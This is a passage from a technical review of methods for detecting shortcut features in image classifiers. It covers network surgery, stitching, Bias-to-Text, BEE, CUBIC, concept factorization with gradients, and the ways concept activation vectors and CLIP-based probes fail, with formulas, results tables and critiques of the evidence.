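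*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used almost the same correlation to find features shared by several networks, including a ResNet-50 and a CLIP model, but kept a pair of maps only if each was among the other's five closest matches. About 50 shared concepts typically remained, including the colour red. This suggests that many of the forced replacements in CLIP are poor matches, although the number isn't directly comparable with 3,840 because it counts clusters of maps that several networks share. Even the stricter method made mistakes. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the matched maps responded where the tongue would normally be.

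Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer. Researchers have often taken good performance as a sign that the networks represent similar things, but *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed that networks with very different biases can be stitched together. Even clustered random noise could be stitched into networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet. Network surgery has no trained layer, so it has less freedom to make unlike networks fit, but a working hybrid still doesn't prove that the two networks use the same cues.

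### Experiments that would test the method

Researchers could test the selection directly in the original classifier by fixing the selected maps at their average values, so that the maps no longer carry information about the image, and measuring how far accuracy falls. They could then repeat this with an equal number of unselected maps from the same layers. If accuracy fell less when the selected maps were fixed, the matching would have missed much of what the classifier uses.

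Another useful control is an untrained ResNet-50. If colour also dominates when its maps go into CLIP, the result for the biased classifier is weak evidence of what that classifier learned. Researchers could also train classifiers on digits whose colour matches the label 100%, 90%, 75% or 50% of the time and measure how often each follows colour on digits with swapped colours. A sound probe should rank the classifiers by their reliance on colour in the same order.

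A stricter kind of stitching suggests a test that doesn't require cutting and joining networks. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a network on small photographs with added pixels whose colour gave away the class. Without those pixels, the network did barely better than guessing. Ordinary stitching still made its deep layers look very similar to those of a network trained on unaltered photographs, even when the team fitted the connecting layer without labels, only to reproduce the second network's activations.

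They then generated new images by adjusting the pixels of noise until the first network's activation nearly matched its activation for a real photograph. When they fitted the connecting layer on these images, the measured similarity quickly fell to chance. The generated images need to preserve only what the first network detects, so the second network may respond to them quite differently.

The same idea could work for digits. Starting from a red 5, researchers could generate images that produce almost the same activation in the digit classifier. An unaltered CLIP could then score these images against the captions. If the classifier detects only colour, many of the images should be red but not look like a 5. The main difficulty is that the images may still look like noise, which CLIP might not interpret reliably.

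Koller and colleagues have released their code, which should make such checks easier, but no follow-up study seems to have run them or applied the method to other datasets. The evidence so far comes from two digits, four captions and a shortcut the team already knew about.

### The claim about saliency maps

Koller and colleagues call the method's superiority over saliency maps their most promising result, but the 2025 paper reports no measured comparison between the two methods. They base this claim on the argument that a saliency map can't separate a digit's colour from its shape. Koller (2023) had already made this argument in a master's thesis, *Caption-based explainable AI*.

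*TextCAM* (2025) provides some of the missing evidence, using a different probe that adds text to saliency maps. It describes a network trained to recognise cubes, balls and cylinders, with 90% of each shape in one colour. Without retraining the network, the experimenters removed the directions in activation space that separated the colours. Accuracy on 300 new images with the same colour pattern rose from 87.7% to 95.3%, above the roughly 90% that a rule based on colour alone would score. The concepts listed by *TextCAM* shifted from colour to shape, but the maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, barely changed. A user with only the Grad-CAM maps would probably have missed the shift. This supports adding words to saliency maps, but it isn't evidence that network surgery finds the right words.

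## Searching for shortcuts that nobody listed

Koller and colleagues scored four captions about colour and shape, so their test could not have revealed that the classifier relied on any other concept, such as stroke thickness. Most of the probes described so far have the same limit, because someone first has to suspect a cue and find pictures or words for it. Four methods also try to find candidate cues, two starting from a classifier's mistakes and two from its weights.

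### Keywords from the captions of mistakes

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, propose a method called Bias-to-Text. Its input is a trained classifier and a set of labelled images, usually a validation set. For each class, a captioning model describes the images that the classifier got wrong, and a keyword extractor picks up to 20 prominent words or short phrases from the captions. CLIP then checks whether each keyword $a$ fits the errors better than the correct predictions:

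$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $\text{sim}(a, D)$ is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and the images in $D$. A word that fits both groups equally well gets a score near zero.

The team applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, using the 1,199 validation images. The network classified 86.7% of the water birds correctly. The word "bamboo" often appeared in the captions of those it missed, and bamboo is in one of the land backgrounds deliberately built into the dataset.

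| Keyword for missed water birds | Score |
|---|---|
| bamboo forest | 3.61 |
| bamboo | 2.85 |
| forest | 2.27 |
| woods | 2.24 |
| bird | −0.09 |
| pond | −0.27 |

Two cosines can't differ by more than 2, so the team must have rescaled the scores, presumably by a factor of 100. The average cosine similarity to "bamboo" would then be 0.0285 higher for the missed water birds than for the recognised ones. The keyword is the cue that misleads the classifier, so "bamboo" among missed water birds means the network treats bamboo as evidence of a land bird.

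To check their score, Kim and colleagues measured how well an image's similarity to each keyword separates correct predictions from errors. For "bamboo" the AUC was 0.29, so the water bird images that the classifier got right were usually less similar to the word than those it got wrong. Across keywords, the AUC had a correlation of −0.95 with the score. The team takes this as evidence that the score reflects how severe a bias is. But both measures compare the same similarities in the same two groups, the score by averages and the AUC by ranks, so they would agree closely even if CLIP were bad at recognising bamboo.

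A comparison with a second network, trained with group distributionally robust optimization, is more informative. Its keywords no longer included "bamboo" or "bamboo forest", but the score for "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97. The score measures how the errors differ from the correct predictions, regardless of how many errors there are, so a network that misclassifies six water birds, all in forests, can score as high as one that misclassifies sixty.

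The most important keywords didn't depend on the captioning model. All five models the team tried produced "forest" and "bamboo" for water birds, though only one produced "rainforest". The scores depend more on the model used to compute them. For blond celebrities, "player" scored 0.35 with CLIP and 2.67 with BLIP-2, so it would pass a cut-off of 1.0, which the team uses for some purposes, only with BLIP-2.

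Someone also has to look at the pictures to interpret a keyword. The team ran an ImageNet classifier on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from countries with different incomes, and "cave" came up for misclassified wardrobes. Wardrobes in poorer homes often stood in dark rooms that resembled caves. On ImageNet, with CLIP as the classifier, "flower" came up for ants that CLIP had labelled as bees, which suggests a shortcut, but "bee" came up for flies because some of the images labelled "fly" actually showed bees.

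The method also needs enough mistakes that reveal the shortcut. Waterbirds provides them because its validation images have balanced backgrounds. If those 1,199 images had the same mix as the training set, only about 14 would show a water bird on land, and a network with 60% accuracy on that group would misclassify five or six. A classifier that uses only colour to tell the red 5s from the green 8s makes no mistakes on held-out data, so there would be no mistakes to caption.

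### Weights that end up near a concept

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by looking at weights instead of errors. Its method, BEE, uses a labelled training set to train a new linear layer on CLIP's image vectors. Each class's weights lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so BEE can compare them with a phrase without any map between networks.

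The weights $w_k$ for class $k$ start at the text vector of the class name, so the untrained layer is equivalent to CLIP's own classification by name. Training then moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. If many photographs of fire trucks also show firemen, the weights for "fire truck" can move towards the text vector for "firemen".

To get candidate concepts, the team captions the training images and extracts phrases from the captions. A language model and WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things, then remove phrases that refer to the classes themselves. For ImageNet the team used only WordNet, which left 368,170 "class-neutral" phrases. The score of a phrase with text vector $c$ for class $k$ is

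$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot c - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot c,$$

where $w_k$ now stands for the trained weights. The subtraction is meant to favour concepts that are close to one class and not to the others, but it only guarantees that at least one class is further away. A phrase with a similarity of 0.3 to 999 classes and 0 to the last one would score 0.3 for all 999.

The formula also ignores the similarity before training. If "firemen" had a similarity of 0.30 to "fire truck" before training and 0.31 afterwards, the score would use 0.31, although nearly all of it came from CLIP. Subtracting the initial similarity would isolate what the training set added. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally separate the two sources, but argue that most of the shortcuts they found come from the dataset.

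To decide how many concepts to keep for a class, the team sorts the scores, smooths the resulting curve and draws a straight line between its ends. The cut-off is where the curve lies furthest below the line. For scores of 10, 4, 2, 1 and 0, the line passes through 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 0. The largest gap is at the second score, so the method would keep two concepts. Multiplying every score by 0.01 would leave the cut-off unchanged, so a class can get a list of concepts even if all their effects are small.

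### Firemen, newspapers and shrimp

The team tested three of BEE's findings on ImageNet by adding the suspected cue to pictures of an unrelated animal. They generated 1,000 pictures for each prompt with the image generator FLUX.1-dev and checked them by hand. The table gives the results, in percent, for CLIP with the trained linear layer.

| Animal | Added to the picture | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Assigned to the suspected class |
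|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0 | 5.3 | 93.4 (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5 | 0.9 | 36.6 (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8 | 10.6 | 37.2 (American lobster) |

The first result is the most convincing, because nearly all of the errors were in the class that BEE had linked to firemen. For the Bernese mountain dog, accuracy fell by 89 points, but only 37% of the pictures were classified as lobsters. ImageNet has a class for carbonara, so the classifier may have chosen that for some of the others. Adding people or a meal can also make the animal smaller or less central. Pictures of peafowl with police officers would have helped separate the effect of firemen from that of a more crowded scene.

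The size of the effect depends on the pictures. On images made by ChatGPT-4o, accuracy fell from 100% on 20 images of peafowl to 50% on 20 images of peafowl with a firefighter. The classifier still labelled every misclassified image "fire truck".

Păduraru and colleagues then tested many networks trained without CLIP on the FLUX pictures. The networks listed below recognised every peafowl in the pictures without firemen.

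| Network | Accuracy on peafowl with firemen |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50, older training recipe | 30.1 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 80.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 55.9 |
| ViT-H/14, with extra pretraining | 99.7 |

Networks unrelated to CLIP also failed, so the link between firemen and fire trucks probably comes at least partly from ImageNet's photographs. The team reports only accuracy for these networks, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with fire trucks. Better training helped the same architecture a great deal, as it did in the suppression experiments of Burgert and colleagues.

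Three examples chosen from 1,000 classes cannot show how many of BEE's other suggestions are right. A test on Waterbirds gives some broader support. The team removed every bird on a mismatched background from the training data, leaving no counterexamples, and used BEE's concepts to penalise the weights during training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9% with BEE's concepts and to 46.6% with random class-neutral concepts.

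### Moving a generic image towards a concept

*CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025) also examines a linear layer on CLIP. It takes its candidates from about 160,000 phrases extracted from a large collection of web captions, not from the dataset under study, and uses the same list for every task.

The method works with two classes and a name that covers all the images, such as "bird" for Waterbirds or "person" for faces. It measures how CLIP's text vector changes when a concept joins this general name, and whether the change points towards one of the classes. If $f(L)$ is the vector for the general name and $f(L, C)$ the vector for the name together with concept $C$, the score is

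$$\cos \alpha_C = n \cdot \frac{f(L, C) - f(L)}{\lVert f(L, C) - f(L) \rVert}, \qquad n = \frac{w_1 - w_0}{\lVert w_1 - w_0 \rVert}.$$

The vector $n$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes and points towards class 1. Suppose that $n = (1, 0)$ and that adding "forest" to "bird" changes the text vector by (−0.3, 0.4). This change has length 0.5, so the score is −0.3/0.5 = −0.6, and the negative sign means that "forest" pushes towards class 0. A change of (−0.03, 0.04) would give the same score, because the formula divides by the length of the change.

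Some of the highest- and lowest-scoring concepts belong to the class, such as "spectacles" in a test for glasses. A text classifier removes these, and the remaining concepts are the suspected shortcuts.

Méndez and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but the term applies only to the concepts. Someone still has to provide class labels for training the linear layer, a name that covers all the images, and a description of the classes for the filter. Once the layer is trained, computing the score requires no images or errors. The team used concept annotations only to check the results.

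For this check, they trained linear layers on versions of Waterbirds in which water backgrounds accompanied one of the classes to varying degrees. They measured each layer's actual reliance on the background with

$$\Delta_C = 50\,\bigl[(a_{\text{wet}} - a_{\text{dry}}) - (b_{\text{wet}} - b_{\text{dry}})\bigr],$$

where $a$ is the accuracy on water birds and $b$ the accuracy on land birds, both as fractions, and the subscripts mark images with and without water. A value of 100 means that the layer answers "water bird" exactly when there is water, and 0 means that water favours neither class.

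| Class paired with water | Images that break the pairing | Actual reliance $\Delta_C$ | CUBIC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 0% | 74.1 | 0.133 |
| Water birds | 29% | 20.6 | 0.084 |
| Neither | 50% | 2.1 | 0.045 |
| Land birds | 29% | −11.4 | −0.002 |
| Land birds | 9% | −47.3 | −0.046 |
| Land birds | 0% | −72.3 | −0.084 |

The score ranks the layers almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99 over all the versions. But a score of zero doesn't mean no reliance on water, since 0.045 corresponds to almost none and −0.046 to a strong reliance. A user can therefore compare two classifiers on the same concept but can't tell from a single score how much a classifier relies on it.

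That offset may differ between concepts, which would make it harder to pick the worst concept from a long list. CUBIC and Bias-to-Text were tested on more than 4,000 versions of the celebrity dataset, each with a planted link between two attributes. CUBIC's first suggestion matched the most influential annotated attribute in 21.3% of cases, and one of its first five did in 37.3%. The figures for Bias-to-Text were 4.4% and 14.5%.

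On Waterbirds, CUBIC and Bias-to-Text performed about equally, differing by only one or two cases out of 24 (12 versions of the dataset, with two classes each). CUBIC's first suggestion was right in 7 cases (29.2%) and Bias-to-Text's in 8 (33.3%). Over the first five suggestions, CUBIC succeeded in 17 cases (70.8%) and Bias-to-Text in 15 (62.5%).

### Taking activations apart

The fourth method needs no text to find a shortcut. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start with a frozen classifier, whose weights they don't change, and a held-out set with class labels. They cut patches from the images that the classifier assigns to a class and collect the patches' activations as the rows of a matrix $A$. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates this matrix as

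$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U, W \ge 0.$$

The columns of $W$ are concept vectors, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one patch. These amounts cannot be negative, so the factorization can only build each activation by adding concepts. On Waterbirds, with ten concepts per class, some of the resulting vectors responded mainly to foliage or open water.

To find out which of these are shortcuts, the method looks at mistakes. It changes the activation $a$ of a misclassified image by a step that lowers the loss,

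$$a' = a - d\, \nabla_a L,$$

and computes the amounts of the concepts again. Suppose a classifier misses 20 water birds, and the step adds the open-water concept in 14 of them. It also mistakes 10 land birds for water birds, and the step removes the concept in 6. The bias score is the average of the two rates, $(0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65$.

The reasoning is that a missed water bird still has the features of a water bird, so the missing feature is probably the water. A land bird mistaken for a water bird lacks those features, so something else, such as the background, must have caused the error. This reasoning is plausible for Waterbirds but not for every mistake. If a classifier misses a bird because leaves hide most of it, the step could add features of the bird and give a core feature a high score.

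The gradient contributes less information than the name suggests. Vitry and colleagues take their activations from the last ReLU layer before the final classification. With two classes, the step for a missed image of class 1 is then

$$a' = a + d\,(1 - p_1)(w_1 - w_0),$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that the classifier gives class 1. Its direction is the same for every such image. The team set $d$ to 20,000, and a step that long probably swamps the original activation, so much the same concepts would be present after every step. For a concept that is always present after a step towards the class and always absent after a step away from it, the score becomes

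$$S = \frac{1 + P(\text{present} \mid \text{false positive}) - P(\text{present} \mid \text{missed image})}{2}.$$

The score would then mainly compare how often a concept occurs in the two kinds of error. The team's finding that the results stop changing at large step sizes fits this interpretation. To reach their threshold of 0.55, a concept would need to be only ten percentage points more common among false positives than among missed images.

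Even so, the score picked out backgrounds on Waterbirds. For concepts above the threshold, the patches that activated them most strongly were, on average, more than 80% background pixels. The team chose the threshold using these results, so the results aren't an independent test of it. The team also correlated the presence of each concept in the test images with the true background. The statistically significant correlations averaged 0.39 for concepts above the threshold and 0.15 for the others.

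On the celebrity dataset, the corresponding averages for gender were only 0.16 and 0.12. No single patch shows gender, and the flagged concepts included lips, eye make-up, dark backgrounds and long blond hair. Hair colour is the core feature in this task, so long blond hair combines it with a possible shortcut, hair length.

### Suppressing the concepts

To test whether the flagged concepts matter, Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from each test image's activation and rescaled the result to the activation's original length. They compared this with suppressing an equal number of random concepts. The coloured digits were MNIST images. Each of the ten classes had a typical colour, and 95% of the training images had the typical colour for their class. The team used three held-out sets of these digits, with colours that were the same as in training, random, or assigned to different digits.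 The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and held-out set | Concepts flagged | No suppression | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.3 | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| Celebrity faces | 3.2 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Digits, training colours | 4.9 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| Digits, random colours | 5.7 | 31.2 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
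| Digits, reassigned colours | 2.7 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 19.1 |

Suppression raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17.9 points and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. Retraining the last layer does much better, at 92.9% with a larger network, but requires background labels.

The gain of 10.4 points on celebrity faces is less certain. Random suppression gave 45.4%, with a reported spread of 17.9 points. The team calls its spreads standard errors, but the mean of ten percentages can't have a standard error that large, so this is probably a standard deviation. If so, the advantage of suppressing flagged concepts over random ones is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. On Waterbirds, the advantage is nearly seven times its standard error.

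### Why it failed on coloured digits

On the coloured digits, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy with all three held-out sets, although the loss was negligible with the set that had reassigned colours. Detection had worked, since the flagged concepts had average correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 with the colours, compared with 0.14 to 0.26 for the others.

Vitry and colleagues suggest that the concept vectors mixed colour with digit shape, so removing colour also removed information that the network needed. Their results are consistent with this explanation, since accuracy fell further as they suppressed more concepts, and suppressing random concepts lowered it even more than suppressing flagged ones.

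The threshold may have contributed too. On digits, scores reliably indicated colour only from about 0.7, but the team suppressed every concept above 0.55. When they applied the method to a network trained on randomly coloured digits, which had no colour shortcut, it still flagged 1.4 or 2.1 concepts on average, depending on the held-out set. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. No concept scored above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 would have prevented this drop.

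The method also never found grey, the colour of the 9s. The team attributes this to the network treating grey as the default and not representing it strongly. If that is right, removing the colour from another digit could make the network more likely to classify it as a 9. Counting how many of the new errors are misclassifications as 9 would test this.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it can examine | Mistakes | Class labels | Training images | Result |
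|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-to-Text | Any classifier | Needed | For held-out images | Not needed | Keywords |
| BEE | A new linear layer on CLIP or a similar model | Not needed | For training images | Needed | Phrases |
| CUBIC | A linear layer on CLIP with two classes | Not needed | To train the layer | To train the layer | Phrases |
| *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* | A classifier with accessible activations and gradients | Needed | For held-out images | Not needed | Concept vectors and image patches |

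The two methods that don't need examples of a classifier's mistakes can't directly examine an existing ResNet-50. They train or inspect a different classifier, and a shortcut found there may not exist in the ResNet-50. BEE's tests on other networks show how to check whether it does. TextCAVs, which maps phrases into a classifier's own activations, can also rank thousands of candidate phrases without examples of mistakes, as Nicolson and colleagues did with sentences from X-ray reports.

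The two methods that do need errors by the classifier depend on where the held-out images come from. Vitry and colleagues say their held-out Waterbirds images have the same correlation between bird type and background as the training data, but they also say the images came from the validation split, which has balanced backgrounds in the original dataset. If they used that split unchanged, their method had many more informative errors than it would with ordinary held-out data. They recommend stress tests or images from a different source when a classifier makes few errors.

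### Finding colour and texture

Most of the shortcuts these methods found are objects and scenes, such as firemen and forests. Only the coloured digits test colour directly, and none of the four teams planted a texture shortcut.

Methods that describe shortcuts in words can find a colour or texture only if a word for it is among the candidates. Bias-to-Text found "hand-drawn" and "vector art" when the team added artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and "snow" when they added artificial snow. A captioning model is likely to mention these features because they cover the whole picture, but it may not mention that an animal's fur is unusually smooth. CUBIC's candidate list does not depend on the dataset's captions. On Waterbirds it produced "yellow forest" and "green canopy", but both phrases combine a colour with a scene.

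For ImageNet's crossword class, BEE's phrases included "crochet squares" and "checkerboard". Both describe a grid pattern, which is arguably a core feature of a crossword. The filter removed words for kinds of crossword but kept words for things that look like one. A class-neutral phrase can therefore describe a legitimate visual feature, so someone has to decide whether each phrase describes a shortcut or a legitimate feature.

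Image patches can show a cue that has no name. On Waterbirds, Vitry and colleagues found a foliage concept in about half of their runs, and one of its strongest patches was a bird's wing with a leaf-like pattern. The concept may represent a texture that leaves and feathers share. But patches, like saliency maps, can't separate the colour of a red stroke from its shape. The team used an image-labelling program to suggest words, and for the red 0s it produced "red hot" and "blood", which point to colour.

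All four methods would probably miss gradual changes in brightness across an entire image. Captions rarely describe such changes, and a small patch shows little of them. Păduraru and colleagues also warn that CLIP's vectors can lose low-level information of this kind, in which case no phrase could recover it.

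## When a concept probe is wrong

A concept probe can learn a shortcut just as a classifier can. The CAV for chief executives, which ranked pinstripes above other stripes, was a mild example.

### A "striped" probe that responds to grass

Suppose a user takes the striped examples from wildlife photographs, mostly zebras and tigers on grass, while most of the random photographs show rooms. In the two-number layer used earlier to explain CAVs, let the first number measure stripes and the second grass. The striped examples average (4, 5) and the random ones average (1, 1), which again gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). This CAV points more towards grass than towards stripes. Along it, the two groups average 6.4 and 1.4, so the boundary lies halfway, at 3.9.

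| Image | Activation (stripes, grass) | Position along the CAV | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | (4, 5) | 6.4 | striped |
| Striped shirt in a room | (4, 1) | 3.2 | not striped |
| Brown horse on grass | (1, 5) | 4.6 | striped |
| Plain sofa in a room | (1, 1) | 1.4 | not striped |

The probe's accuracy would be close to 100% on held-out photographs from the same two collections, because they would mostly resemble the zebra and the sofa. A cow class with last-layer weights of (0, 1) responds only to grass, but its sensitivity to this CAV is 0.8, so the user would wrongly conclude that stripes make the classifier predict cows.

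TCAV's significance test wouldn't detect the error, because every run uses the same striped examples. The user could expose it with counterexamples, by replacing the rooms with plain animals on grass, which average (1, 5). The difference between the groups then becomes (3, 0), the CAV becomes (1, 0), and the cow class's sensitivity drops to 0. But the user has to suspect grass before choosing those pictures.

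### Probes trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can do without ever seeing its concept. They used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each one, they trained a standard probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then built a deliberately wrong probe:

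1. They ran the standard "horse" probe on more photographs without horses.
2. They collected 50 that the probe wrongly classified as horses.
3. They trained a new probe to separate these 50 false positives from photographs that also contained no horses.

They call the resulting direction a false-positive CAV. They tested how well both probes distinguished photographs with the object from photographs without it. The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false-positive probes 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The average cosine similarity between the standard and false-positive directions was 0.62. For comparison, the standard CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

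The 74% shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without representing its concept, but it is weaker evidence about what standard probes use. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count a feature as spurious if it predicts the concept without being necessary for it, and the false positives for "dog" seem to share features of living animals, such as fur and legs. Unlike a lawn, these are parts of a dog. The similarity of 0.62 may also come partly from the procedure, because the standard probe selected the false positives. Repeating the procedure with a probe trained on randomly labelled photographs would show how much similarity the selection alone produces.

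The team also tried to repair standard CAVs by subtracting the part they share with the false-positive CAV:

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v - (v \cdot v_{\text{fp}})\, v_{\text{fp}}.$$

At a similarity of 0.62, this removes 38% of the CAV's squared length. For "car", the team generated pictures that strongly activate each direction, and the repaired CAV's picture showed less vegetation and road. They present the repair as an idea for future research and give no accuracy figures for it. They acknowledge that adding the false positives to the negative training images might work better.

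### Measuring what a probe represents

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to use alongside ordinary accuracy. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after they replace the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The segmentation score measures where the probe finds its evidence. For a layer with $H \times W$ positions, the contribution of position $(h, w)$ to the probe's output is

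$$\phi_{hw} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_c v_{chw}\, a_{chw},$$

where $c$ runs over the filters. The score is the share of the positive contributions that falls on the object. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe responds to a change that leaves the concept in place, such as a mirror image or a new background. If the change alters the activation by $\Delta a$, robustness is

$$1 - \frac{|v \cdot \Delta a|}{\lVert \Delta a \rVert},$$

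averaged over the images.

They also compared several ways of training a probe. Segmentation probes learn from outlines of the object to predict where it is in the image. Mixed probes average the standard and segmentation directions. A position-independent version of each probe gives each filter the same weight everywhere in the image. The table shows results for 50 examples with the concept and 50 without. These come from a separate set of runs, in which the standard probe averaged 83%.

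| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Standard, position-independent | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Segmentation, position-independent | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
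| Mixed, position-independent | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

On random backgrounds, the standard probe did little better than guessing, and the best probe reached only 61%. Some of this drop probably comes from editing the images. When Xiao and colleagues swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9, accuracy fell even when the new background came from the same class. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not report a same-class control.

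Most of the robustness scores, though high, are lower than a random direction would get. In a layer with about 100,000 numbers, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change, which gives it a robustness of about 0.997. This means a probe that represents nothing would also score very well, so robustness is informative only if the probe is accurate.

Segmentation probes depend less on the background, but they may replace one shortcut with another. For "car", the standard probe responded to wheels and road, while the segmentation probe responded to shiny metal, which is closer to a texture than to a car. Segmentation probes also need an outline of the concept in every positive training image. The team tested only objects, and a property such as "greyscale" would be harder to outline.

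Subtracting averages gave the lowest hard accuracy, although Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for producing stable CAVs. Adding examples improved the standard probe but not this method. One horse on a beach among 99 on pasture barely changes an average, so the CAV can be stable and still represent pasture.

A poorly aligned probe can still carry some information about its concept. Moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the predicted probability of dog breeds in about 70% of cases, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

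### The comparison images and the layer

A CAV also depends on the images used as examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues probed a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, for features that doctors look for. When these examples were random skin images, the probes were only 50% to 65% accurate. When they were images in which experts had marked the feature as absent, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the CAVs no longer matched their names. The CAV for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other.

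Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the shared negative images. If those images show no blood vessels, both CAVs may simply represent the presence of vessels. The team concluded that the resulting TCAV scores could not be interpreted, even though they looked plausible. Many scores agreed across layers, and the irregular features raised the score for malignant lesions, as doctors would expect. The team recommends checking whether CAVs for opposite concepts point in different directions before computing any scores.

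They also recommend testing several layers, because the results can conflict. For "ruler", a possible shortcut in skin photographs, the result from one layer suggested that rulers raised the malignancy score, and the result from another suggested that they lowered it. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, for 14% of concept-class pairs, about a quarter or more of the layers gave results that conflicted with those from the rest. Such a conflict shows that the result is unreliable, but not which layer to trust.

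### Yellow, bananas and red triangles

Bananas are usually yellow, so the CAVs for "yellow" and "banana" may overlap. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with red triangles, using generated images whose colours, shapes and textures they controlled. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two CAVs were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

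In the dataset where only triangles could be red, TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", even though the class doesn't depend on colour. The usual comparison with random CAVs didn't prevent this. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so the team concluded that the network probably didn't use red and that the score was misleading.

That conclusion isn't certain, because every red shape in that dataset was a triangle. Red was evidence for a triangle, so the network could have used it without making a mistake. Testing the network on red striped squares, which the dataset doesn't contain, would distinguish the two explanations. If they raised the logit for "striped triangles" more than blue striped squares did, the network would be using red.

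Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to remove the overlap by training many CAVs together. They add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert C C^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The rows of $C$ are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, so $C C^{\top}$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of $C C^{\top} - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and is zero when all the CAVs are perpendicular. A larger $\alpha$ gives the penalty more weight.

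The team tested this on 40 attributes of celebrity faces. When they moved an image generator's activations along the ordinary CAV for "necktie", the faces gained moustaches and glasses as well as neckties. The new CAV added neckties with fewer side effects. A moderate $\alpha$ made the CAVs almost perpendicular without lowering their average accuracy, but a very large one made them much less accurate. Accuracy rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young".

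Erogullari and colleagues ran a stricter test with a planted shortcut. They added a timestamp to 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so that the two would tend to appear together. They then trained a network to recognise blond hair and tried to remove its reliance on the timestamp by subtracting the timestamp direction from its activations. The ordinary CAV helped slightly on images with timestamps, but accuracy on clean images fell sharply because the subtraction also removed other concepts. The new CAV worked well on both kinds of image.

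This method separates only the concepts the user has listed. If "grass" is missing from the list, a "striped" CAV can be perpendicular to every listed concept and still point towards grass. Some overlap between concepts is also legitimate. Most bananas are yellow, so a "banana" direction with all the yellow removed no longer fully represents bananas.

### Errors inherited from CLIP

Text probes have a different weakness, since CLIP may associate a word with the wrong images. *From What to How* describes a search for such cases. The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

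$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

Their stock had 30,000 directions, called components, of which at most 64 could be active for any image. If $y$ is the similarity between the image and a class name, they estimate the contribution of component $j$ as

$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

which approximates how much the similarity would fall if they set that component to zero.

For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much each component usually contributed on images of that class. They then looked at images of other things that CLIP still matched closely with the class name. If a component's contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual average, they inspected the images by hand. This produced over 220 failure cases of four kinds:

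- **Compound nouns (78 cases):** in a name such as "Egyptian cat", the meaning depends on how the words combine.
- **Ambiguous words (76 cases):** "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.
- **Spurious visual cues (57 cases):** the image contains something that often accompanies the class.
- **Text inside the image (21 cases):** printed words or letters influence the match.

Ambiguity can affect a probe for colour as well, since "orange" is also a fruit.

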